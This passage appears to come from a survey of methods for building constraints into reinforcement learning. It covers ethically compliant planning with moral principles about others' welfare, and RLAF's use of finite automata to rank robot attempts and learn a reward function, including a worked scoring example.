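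*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extends the method to moral principles that refer to other people's welfare, such as utilitarianism and the Golden Rule. They argue that earlier methods, which mix moral penalties into the task reward, can't guarantee compliance. However, the work of generating the constraints can grow exponentially with the number of people the agent must consider. Approximation would reduce this work, but they question when it is acceptable for a rule meant to prevent cutting corners.

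Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use logic to produce the preferences from which an agent learns. Their method suits tasks in which the order of events matters. For example, a robot may have to put the drawing in a folder before it clears the desk. Whether clearing the desk is good depends on what happened earlier, so a reward function that depends only on the desk's current state can't express the task. A finite automaton, a small machine that changes state after certain events, can record whether the robot has filed the drawing. Adding the automaton's state to the state of the world makes the Markov assumption true again.

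The automaton also scores complete attempts. One scoring rule is

score = w_s × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w_s much larger than w_d. With weights of 100 and 1, a robot that files the drawing and stops six steps from the desk scores 94. One that clears the desk first and ends up two steps from the folder scores −2. The method uses only the ranking, so the exact weights matter less than they would in a reward function. It fits a reward function to many such comparisons and trains the agent on it, much as other systems learn from human comparisons.

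Learning a reward function from rankings often worked better in grid worlds and continuous environments than assigning rewards directly to the automaton's steps. Alinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if the rankings are consistent, the learned reward function can represent the task, and the agent explores enough.

Because no person takes part in the learning, comparisons are easy to obtain, but the preferences are fixed in advance. If the person would rather throw the drawing away, the automaton will still give a higher rank to every attempt that files it, and the agent will never learn what the person prefers.
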